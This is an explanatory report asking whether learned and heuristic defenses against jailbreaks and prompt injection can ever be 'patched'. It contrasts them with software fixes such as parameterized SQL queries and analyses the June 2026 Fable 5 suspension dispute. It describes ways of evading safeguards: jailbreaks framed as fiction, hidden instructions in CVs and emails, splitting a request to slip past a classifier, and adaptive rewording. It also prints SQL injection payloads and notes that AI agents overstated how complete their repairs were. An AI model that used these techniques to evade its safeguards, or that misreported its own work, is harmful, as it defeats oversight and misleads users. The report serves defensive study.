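# Can learned or heuristic defenses against manipulation of AI systems ever be considered patched?

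## How AI systems are manipulated and how they are defended

Manipulating an AI system means giving it input designed to make it do something its developer or user has forbidden or did not intend. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which companies first train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

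Developers protect these models largely with other trained models and hand-written rules. These defenses block attacks at some rate, but none does so with certainty. When someone reports an attack that gets through and the developer announces a fix, the fix may stop one wording or a whole family of wordings. The difference matters because attackers who find that one method has stopped working try another.

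### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the person using a model prompts it in a way that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a school's tutoring assistant is instructed to give hints but not finished answers. It refuses when a pupil asks for the answers directly, but when the pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer sheet aloud, it writes the play with the answers in it. The pupil needed only ordinary text to do this, because the model's training to withhold answers did not carry over to plays.

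Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock a very specific behavior, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole range of forbidden tasks. The pupil's trick would be narrow if it worked only on one arithmetic sheet, and close to universal if it worked in every subject the school teaches.

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them against its user's interest. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. An employer has a model score each CV against the job requirements, and one candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve the application. The candidate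 can do this without access to the employer's software. The trick can work because the model receives the employer's instruction and the CV as one stretch of text and has no built-in way to tell a command from a document.

In that example the damage is a bad shortlist. The damage can be greater when developers turn models into agents by connecting them to tools such as email accounts, browsers and payment systems. According to David C, the possible harm is then the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, describes an email with hidden text instructing an agent to send out a company's recent internal messages. A single text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker does not have to pick a target. The danger is greatest where an agent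 can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

AI systems are also easier to attack through tools. OpenAI found low failure rates when testers attacked its GPT-5.6 models directly in chat and higher ones when the attack arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, with targets ranging from Claude's browser extension to an agent's stored memory. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are also developing their own injection tools.

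### The defenses, in the order a request meets them

An input rule rejects any message that matches a phrase or pattern a developer has listed as typical of attacks. It is a heuristic defense, meaning a hand-written rule or signature that catches typical attacks but isn't guaranteed to catch all of them. Input rules need few resources and are easy to inspect, but David C is wary of them because an attacker can rephrase a sentence in endless ways.

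The request then goes to a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. A classifier is a learned defense because its behavior comes from training on examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds one. Staff write a set of rules, called a constitution, that separates permitted from forbidden content in a given field. They develop training data from those rules and train the classifier on it. To change what the classifier blocks, they revise the rules and train again. People can read the rules, but the trained classifier only approximates them, and no one can tell by inspecting it which requests it will block.

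A filter against prompt injection has to check something other than the user's request, which is innocent. Many of Anthropic's products therefore run a detector over tool results, meaning the pages, emails and files an agent fetches, before the model acts on them.

The model's safety training is also a learned defense, and it applies to inputs that get past the filters. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests and, to resist injection, to follow its real instructions over text in a document that only looks like an instruction. The defense can vary by user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes a refusal boundary that the company can tighten for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

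Some classifiers run while the model writes and take as input its activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. They add very little computation because the model computes these numbers anyway. OpenAI added such classifiers to two of its GPT-5.6 models for sensitive subjects. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that on a fixed set of jailbreaks, these classifiers did about as well as small separate ones, and that the two kinds together could do better than either alone.

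Output classifiers check the answer before or while it reaches the user. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, each working without access to the other's text. Attackers exploited this by scattering a forbidden request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, or by having the model answer in substitute words that made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer as it is generated, together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they later added a lightweight classifier that screens all traffic and sends about a tenth of it to a more accurate classifier that needs more compute.

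Nobody can calculate how much security any of these trained layers provides, whether it is training against known attacks or a detector outside the model. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this weakness to the problem itself. Researchers who studied attacks on image classifiers could assume a limit on the attacker, such as altering each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and study what happened within that limit. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text, and "harmful" has no formal definition.

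The last layer consists of limits in ordinary code on what the model may do, such as a program that refuses to send mail outside the company whatever the model requests. Such a limit is deterministic, as a phrase filter is, but unlike the filter it works without having to recognize an attack. Other checks at this layer are learned. Anthropic's "auto mode" pairs the detector on incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in a browser, with the model reasoning before it acted and attackers getting ten attempts per scenario. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without these safeguards and in none with them.

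Developers also use defenses that operate outside the conversation. In a later post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic lists access controls, which restrict who can use a capability, and offline monitoring, which looks for misuse afterward.

### How a score becomes a decision

A classifier gives each input a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks the input. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, since a nurse asking about a poison may use the same words as a poisoner. Wherever the developer puts the threshold, the system will miss some attacks and block some harmless requests, which are called false positives.

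Take an invented service that receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 99,900 | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 100 | – |
| 0.5 | 95 | 2,000 | 76 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 8,000 | 1,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 25 more attacks and blocks 1,900 more harmless requests. Lowering it one step further catches only four more attacks and blocks another 6,000 harmless requests. At 0.5, the classifier catches 95% of the attacks, but fewer than one in twenty of the requests it blocks are attacks, because harmless requests are so much more common. A threshold of zero would block everything, and Rando and colleagues point out that a model that refuses all requests is trivially safe but useless.

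In practice, developers may start by choosing an acceptable refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the system resisted attackers. Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers had refused 0.38% of real traffic, and the newest version flagged 0.05%.

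When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately had the classifiers block many requests that were probably benign. This buffer, which it calls a safety margin, meant that an attack had further to go before it reached anything dangerous. The question "What is protein?" got one user moved to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though the same question soon got a normal answer. When Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier that month to stop a reported bypass, false positives on routine coding also went up. OpenAI made a similar trade-off with the most capable GPT-5.6 model. Its cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and OpenAI concedes that they can get in the way of benign users.

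Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both because it separates the scores of harmful and harmless requests more. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but that is much less precise than the 85% figure, and the drop in blocked requests alone doesn't show whether more attacks now get through. The margin and the number of false positives can also move in opposite directions. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 commentary on the next release, notes a wider margin for cybersecurity but fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch.

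### Static tests and adaptive attackers

Defenses are usually measured by the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attack goals achieved at least once. These two rates can differ widely in the same experiment. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each. When the model reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%), which is the more relevant figure when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

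About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, and those successes fell in 13 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally weak, chance would have spread them over roughly 27. The remaining weakness is therefore concentrated in particular scenarios, and an attacker who finds one of them can expect to succeed there again.

Either rate depends on what counts as success. Cunningham and colleagues asked each system eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. Many tests are cruder. Rando and colleagues note that the language models that often grade answers may count anything other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless, and that a strong attack may fool the grader as well as the model being tested.

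The figures also depend on how the attacker behaves. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. One that Anthropic uses draws on 1,130 prompt injections, selected because they worked across several models. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, as did 2.0% of attackers allowed fifteen attempts. Static tests are easy to repeat and good for comparing models, but they become less useful once models score near the top. Anthropic has retired an earlier benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases.

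An adaptive attacker observes how a defense responds and changes the attack accordingly. In the invented service above, with the threshold at 0.5, one attack in twenty gets through. Suppose the attacker keeps rewording a blocked request, and each new wording has the same one-in-twenty chance. After 14 wordings, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. A static test containing only the first wording would still record a block. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from each refusal which changes help.

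Anthropic tried to measure that kind of pressure with its 40-scenario test. The attacking program had some advantages over real attackers, who usually cannot see the system they are targeting and risk detection with every failed attempt. It also practiced on the same scenarios used in the test. However, it practiced against earlier models before using its attacks on Opus 5, which made the test easier for Opus 5.

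## What a patch is in ordinary software, and how often it holds

The word "patched" comes from ordinary software, where a patch is a change to a program's code that repairs a flaw. People who call a security flaw patched usually assume that the developer found the cause in the code and removed it, that a test shows the old attack failing, and that later versions will keep the repair.

Stone wrote *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) for Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Stone calls a patch complete only if it is both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch prevents all exploitation of the flaw. A comprehensive patch applies the fix everywhere it is needed, so it also covers variants, which are closely related flaws or other routes to the same one.

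Testing a patch against the old attack falls well short of that standard. Researchers who report a flaw usually send a proof of concept, a sample attack that demonstrates one route to it. Stone found that vendors often block only that route.

### SQL injection, a flaw with a complete repair

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a piece of SQL into a field meant for ordinary data, and the database runs it as part of a command. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide for programmers, uses the example of a program that looks up a customer's balance by pasting the customer's name into a query. For a customer called tom, the finished query might read:

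`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

Suppose an attacker enters `tom' or '1'='1` as the name. The quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns every customer's balance.

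A developer could respond with a filter that rejects quotation marks. This attack then fails, but a customer called O'Brien can no longer look up a balance. The filter also misses other attacks. If the same program looks up accounts by number, an attacker doesn't need quotation marks there, because numbers in SQL are written without them. The attacker can enter `7 or 1=1`. If the developer then bans the word "or", the attacker can enter `account_number`, the name of the column itself. The condition becomes `account_number = account_number`, which is again true for every account, and the input contains only letters and an underscore.

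Escaping is a more careful version of this approach. The program marks special characters so that the database treats them as plain text. OWASP strongly discourages developers from relying on escaping, which it says is not guaranteed to prevent every SQL injection.

The better repair is a parameterized query. The developer writes the command with a placeholder where the name will go:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

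The developer defines the SQL command first, and the program passes the name separately, so the database never treats the name as SQL. If an attacker enters `tom' or '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with that exact name and finds none.

A parameterized query works without detecting attacks, so it also handles inputs that nobody has thought of yet. It lets O'Brien use the service again, too. A developer can check the repair by reading the code and confirming that no query pastes in text from a user. Unlike a safety classifier, a parameterized query has no threshold to set, so the developer doesn't have to trade missed attacks against false positives. Language-model prompts have no equivalent of the parameterized query.

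The guarantee has limits. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name, column name or sort direction. For these, OWASP recommends that the program choose from a fixed list of permitted options. A parameterized query also doesn't stop an attacker who enters another customer's ordinary name, because that requires checking access rights. And it protects only the queries in which developers use it. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) studied flaws that took more than one patch to fix, and SQL injection was still the eighth most common type.

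### How often patches fall short

Most flaws have no repair this clean. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected more than 4,000 fixes for 3,094 publicly catalogued flaws in open-source software. They searched each project's change history for later changes that mentioned the same flaw or its fix, and found more than one change for 22% of the flaws. They excluded flaws whose changes were all made within a day, since these were probably single repairs in several pieces. They then examined a random 50 of the remaining 440 flaws by hand.

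In 26 of the 50 cases, the first fix had not fully fixed the vulnerability. In 17 it had introduced new errors, and four cases had both problems. Li and Paxson extrapolated from these results to the whole collection and estimated that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors. In the hand-checked cases, developers typically took half a year to complete an incomplete fix.

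With only 50 cases, the true share of incomplete fixes could be anywhere from about 5% to 9% from sampling error alone. The method also misses failures that nobody has noticed and those whose repair doesn't refer to the original flaw. Li and Paxson therefore think their figures are more likely too low than too high.

Qi and colleagues found smaller shares in a newer and much larger count. Of 25,113 open-source flaws with recorded patches, 1,646 had several patches. The first fix was incomplete for 641 flaws (2.6% of the total) and introduced a bug for 119 (0.5%). These shares are probably smaller because the count missed later patches, not because patches have improved. It included only patches listed in the US National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts rarely return to an entry after publishing it. Li and Paxson had searched the projects' own histories for that reason.

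One of the incomplete fixes was in a Linux file system. The developers added a check that rejected a certain number if it was too large. But the program stored the number in a form that allowed negative values, so a very large input could become negative and pass the check. Eighteen days later, they fixed the problem by changing how the program stored the number.

Automated tools have not helped much to spot such gaps. Qi and colleagues gave seven trained flaw detectors code from before and after the final fix, and none classified even half of it correctly. The detectors often gave the same label to every version of a function because the versions differed so little. The study left out large language models, which might have seen the flaws in training, so it didn't measure how well current AI systems would do.

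In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) assembled working exploits for flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. They tried each exploit on the version that the flaw's public advisory or the project's history identified as patched. In 94 cases, the exploit still worked on the version named in the advisory. Some of those advisories may list the wrong version. But in two packages, even the newest release was open to attack while every advisory listed it as safe. One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000.

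The same type of flaw also recurs in the same package. Afonso and colleagues found that 45% of the advisories published in 2026 concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in that package, compared with at most 10% in any year through 2024. One AI agent, OpenClaw, accounted for 40% of these repeats, but the share was still 34% without it. The new flaw may be in different code, so these figures don't measure how often patches fail. Part of the increase may come from AI-assisted searches that turn up old flaws. Still, a developer who patches one way for attackers to reach private files may leave others open.

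### What attackers do with an incomplete patch

A 7% failure rate can be more serious than it sounds, because attackers look for flaws that are easy to exploit rather than choosing targets at random. They can also use an incomplete patch to work out where to look.

Of the 18 exploited zero-days that had come to light by June 15, 2022, at least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched, according to Stone's (2022) mid-year review for Project Zero. Four of those nine were variants of zero-days from 2021. Stone concluded that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the 18. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports a somewhat lower share of variants for the full year, 17 of 41, up from 6 of 24 in 2020.

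These shares can't be compared directly with Li and Paxson's 7%, because they count attacks rather than patches, and only the attacks that someone detected. Google acknowledges that the rise since 2020 may partly reflect defenders getting better at recognizing variants. Zero-days have continued to appear since then, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in 2025.

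Attackers sometimes had to change very little. Between late 2018 and early 2020, one group exploited four flaws in Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine, as Stone recounts. Each time, the engine failed to track certain variables and freed memory that a script could still reach. Microsoft's patch for the second flaw didn't stop even the original proof of concept. Microsoft released another patch in November 2019, and by January the group had a new exploit. Sample code for the new flaw differed from the earlier version mainly in referring to a variable by name instead of by its position in a list. In April 2020 Microsoft patched another flaw in the same engine.

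Later changes to the code can also undo a complete patch. In a separate post, Stone (2022) traced one such case in Safari, Apple's browser. In 2013 developers fixed a memory flaw on every route to it, including routes that the original report had not mentioned, and added a test. In December 2016 a developer reorganizing the code removed the protection from one route, in a change that touched 95 files. The 2013 test did not catch this because it covered a different route. The flaw stayed open for five years, and attackers exploited it before developers fixed it again in January 2022. Software developers call the return of a fixed flaw a regression.

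Even a patch that holds protects only the people who receive it. The chip designer ARM released a fixed graphics driver in October 2022, and Google found attackers exploiting the flaw in November. Android did not include the fix until April 2023. Companies that run a language model on their own servers have an advantage because they can change a safeguard for all users at once.

### AI agents that attack and repair software

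In the cases above, finding a way around a patch took skilled people days or months. AI agents can now try it immediately. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had agents attack and repair the same software. They used five test environments whose flaws had no public description or fix, so that a model was less likely to recall the answer from its training. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated, and the fifth was a variant of a protocol that they had constructed.

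In one part of the study, an attacking agent and a defending agent, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, played 576 rounds against each other. The agents' sessions and the changes to the software carried over between rounds. The attacker could read the defender's patch, and the defender could see the attacker's exploits. The defender won a round if it submitted a repair that built successfully, resisted attack and left the program working, and otherwise the attacker won.

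The main analysis covers the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and submitted a change to the code. The attacker won 115 of them. The table also shows results from a separate test in which seven AI systems tried to repair the same software without an opponent. The best possible score on that test is 1.

| Environment | Average repair score without an opponent | Rounds with a code change | Rounds won by the attacker |
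|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 49 | 47 |
| B | 0.38 | 21 | 21 |
| C | 0.00 | 11 | 11 |
| D0 | 0.00 | 14 | 14 |
| D1 | 0.08 | 22 | 22 |

These results don't show that attackers can get around 98% of patches, because the rounds are not independent trials. Sessions continued from one round to the next, so a defender that misunderstood a flaw could lose many rounds in a row for the same reason. The attacker also won whenever a repair broke the program, and Heldt and colleagues reviewed the state of the patch in detail for only five rounds. In environments C, D0 and D1, the agents could hardly produce a working repair even without an opponent, so the 47 attacker wins there may reflect the difficulty of writing the patch.

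The study also found that stopping the original exploit did not always stop the attacker. In one round the researchers reviewed, a test confirmed that the defender's change had stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and found another way in. The researchers also looked at 524 intervals between code changes during which the original exploit no longer worked. Another exploit worked in 92 of them, or about 18%. These intervals are not independent either, and some captured unfinished repairs. But the count includes only exploits that someone tried, so more of these versions may have been open to attack.

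The agents also declared success too soon. In a separate check of repairs to the nonpublic software, 9 of the 12 that an agent had called complete received less than full marks.

Developers can use the same kind of contest to improve a patch before they release it. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that keeps attacking its own repairs and turns every successful attack into a test that later versions must pass. This raised the share of attack routes blocked from 78.1% to 84.7% among routes that the official fixes had closed, and from 42.1% to 62.5% among routes that the official fixes had left open. Developers eventually closed 14 of the routes in the second group, sometimes many years later, with the longest delay being nine and a half years.

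### What remains of the difference

In practice, calling ordinary software patched often means only that the reported attack no longer works and nobody has found another yet. A developer could say the same of a safety classifier after retraining it.

But code sometimes allows a stronger repair. For example, a developer who uses a parameterized query for a field can show why no value entered there can become a command. Other measures make a class of flaw harder to exploit without eliminating it. Browser makers introduced several of these around 2022, and the number of exploited browser zero-days fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022. Google credits these defenses for part of the drop but notes that attackers were moving to other parts of the device.

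In a footnote to its post on Fable 5, Anthropic says that no software is immune to vulnerabilities, but that in general they are "more straightforwardly discovered and patched than LLM jailbreaks". The company gives no figures. The claim is plausible, though, because a developer with the source code can trace an exploit to the lines that allowed it and search for the same mistake elsewhere. Retraining a classifier lets a developer measure how many attacks it now blocks, but there are no corresponding lines to inspect.

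## Five things "fixed" can mean, tested on the Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to fix a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or take the model off the market. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because "fixed" can mean at least five things for a learned or heuristic defense.

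### The five meanings

The names in this table are working labels, not established terms in the field.

| Label | Meaning | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance fix | The reported input no longer works. | Repeated runs of that input on the deployed system all fail. | The same input works again. |
| Technique fix | The defense blocks variations of the reported method at a stated rate. | A test on fresh variations confirms the rate. | Fresh variations get through clearly more often than the rate allows. |
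| Class fix | No input of a defined kind can succeed, for a reason that the developer can show. | Others can check the argument, for example by reading the code. | One input of that kind succeeds. |
| Cost fix | Attacks remain possible but cost more than they are worth to the attackers considered. | Capable testers measure the cost, and the developer compares it with what named attackers stand to gain. | Someone finds a cheaper attack, or an attacker appears who gains more. |
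| Consequence fix | Attackers can still fool the model, but something prevents or bounds the harm that follows. | Testers assume that the attack succeeds and find no way past the bound. | A successful attack does more harm than the bound allows. |

The school's tutoring assistant illustrates how these differ. It gave away the answers when a pupil asked for a play about a teacher reading them aloud. If it now refuses that exact request, the school has an instance fix. Confirming even this takes several runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next try.

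For a technique fix, the developer first has to define the technique. "Asking for a play" is much narrower than "asking for any fiction in which someone states the answers", and a high block rate is easier to reach on the narrow version. The test also needs variations that the developer didn't use in training, since a classifier may do much better on examples it has seen. If the developer claims a 99% block rate, one request for a puppet show that gets through doesn't refute it, but twenty successes in a hundred attempts would.

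A class fix rests on an argument about how the system works. Suppose the school stops giving the assistant the answer sheet. No prompt can then make the assistant copy a sheet it never received, and anyone can confirm this by checking what the school's program sends to the model. But a model that can do arithmetic may still work out the answers itself, so the fix rules out only copying the sheet, which is a smaller class than giving away answers.

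A cost fix depends on some arithmetic. Suppose an attacker spends an amount D to discover a technique and then uses it for n successful attacks. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the average cost of each success is

D/n + c/p

The cost fix holds as long as one success takes more effort than V, its value to the attacker. A pupil who needs two hours of rewording to get out of a ten-minute exercise has no reason to bother. But if one determined pupil finds a working prompt and shares it with thirty classmates, each of them needs only a minute to copy it, and the cost fix fails even though nobody changed the assistant.

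The school could also leave the assistant unchanged and base all marks on supervised exams. Pupils could trick it as easily as before, but it would earn them no marks. This would be a consequence fix. Developers can often build one against prompt injection, since ordinary code can stop an email that a fooled agent tries to send. Jailbreaks that extract dangerous information are harder to contain, because nobody can take the answer back once the user has read it.

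A single change can fit more than one label. For example, retraining a classifier to block most variations of a method also increases the effort an attacker needs. The developer would still have to show that the attack now takes more effort than it is worth.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards on Fable 5 were meant to keep that ability from the general public.

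Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past those safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to raise concerns, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

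On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. That evening, a letter placed the models under export controls and barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes the shutdown as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

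David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X that weekend. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, Fortune (2026) reported on June 14. According to Sacks, the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the issue or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that Sacks also said the government would lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

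Other people described the events differently. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026), for a June 18 article, that the government had given no sign of concern before the warning. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the reported technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was "not currently possible for any model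 provider". It argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

Anthropic also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders would normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, summed up the jailbreak in *The Once And Future Fable #3* as "fix this code".

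Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government on a new safety classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

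### The safety margin and three kinds of jailbreak

Anthropic called the bypass minor because of where it fell in the company's own classification of cybersecurity requests. In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic sorts these requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. High-risk dual use includes developing exploits, which criminals do but professional testers also do with permission. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Benign use includes debugging, secure coding and installing patches.

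Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block the two more dangerous categories. The safety margin also covers a large share of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. The tutoring assistant would have a similar margin if the school told it to refuse any worked example that resembled the homework. A pupil who talked it into giving such an example would have broken a rule but still wouldn't have the answers.

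Anthropic ranks minor jailbreaks below narrow harmful and universal ones. In a minor jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something the classifiers should have blocked, but which mostly lies within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak goes past the margin to a specific harmful behavior. In late June, Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor.

Calling the result minor fits Anthropic's definitions for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same ones. The exploit code is less clear-cut, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says that it blocks automatic exploit generation. It still calls the result minor because every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.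 Its description of minor jailbreaks also allows for borderline cases, saying that they may sometimes reach into "ambiguously harmful behavior".

The margin is a distance measured by the classifier, so it helps most with harmful requests that look slightly less harmful than they are. It can fail when an attacker makes a harmful request look entirely ordinary, as the Amazon technique illustrates. A request to fix code looks much like the secure coding that Anthropic wants to allow, but a model has to find the flaws before it can fix them. Widening the margin enough to catch such requests would also block some ordinary programming.

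### Which fix each side meant

The administration's demand, as Sacks described it, concerned one jailbreak. An instance fix would have met it on a literal reading, and a technique fix would have met it on a more sensible one. The new classifier later showed that either was possible. But ninety minutes was very little time to retrain and test a classifier, so by Friday afternoon withdrawing the model was the only practical option. Withdrawal prevents further harm through the model but also ends every legitimate use.

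The complaint that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen implies a much stricter standard. To meet it, a developer would need a class fix for jailbreaks in general, and Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to at least some jailbreaks. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, made a more modest complaint, telling Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access".

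Anthropic's June 12 statement described both cost and consequence fixes. The company had tried to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow and to make universal ones very expensive to produce. It also monitored use to detect and shut down successful attacks, and had begun keeping customer data for 30 days partly for that purpose. In its view, the reported bypass didn't undermine these defenses because attackers could get the same results elsewhere.

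So Sacks and Anthropic could both be right: the jailbreak worked, but it gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but anyone with the report could repeat Anthropic's comparison with other models. Moussouris, who read the report, agreed that the response was out of proportion. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so the government's side is hard to assess.

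Anthropic delivered a technique fix on June 30. It named a method and a block rate, and it acknowledged that the fix increased false positives. It didn't publish how many variations the rate was based on or explain how testers had produced them. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement is useful outside support, but it doesn't confirm the 99% block rate, and even if that rate is correct, an attacker who can try many times could still get through. Anthropic says that the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, which is a claim about consequences.

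The new classifier may have done little to keep attackers from getting the results that the Amazon researchers got. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards block the request, someone who repeats what the researchers asked could get much the same result. The tests also support Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor.

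The government accepted less than its broader complaint implied. The conditions Stanciuc reports are continuing duties to find and address risks, which make sense only if both sides expected more jailbreaks.

### Scales for the severity of a jailbreak

Much of the dispute was about whether this jailbreak was serious enough to need an urgent fix, and no common standard existed for deciding that. Software developers have the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a similar system for cybersecurity jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes.

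| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools give the same result. | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts. |
| Breadth | For how many different tasks does the technique work? | It works on a single vulnerability. | It works on many targets or kinds of attack. |
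| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries. | One prompt works on the first or second try. |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret. | It is already public. |

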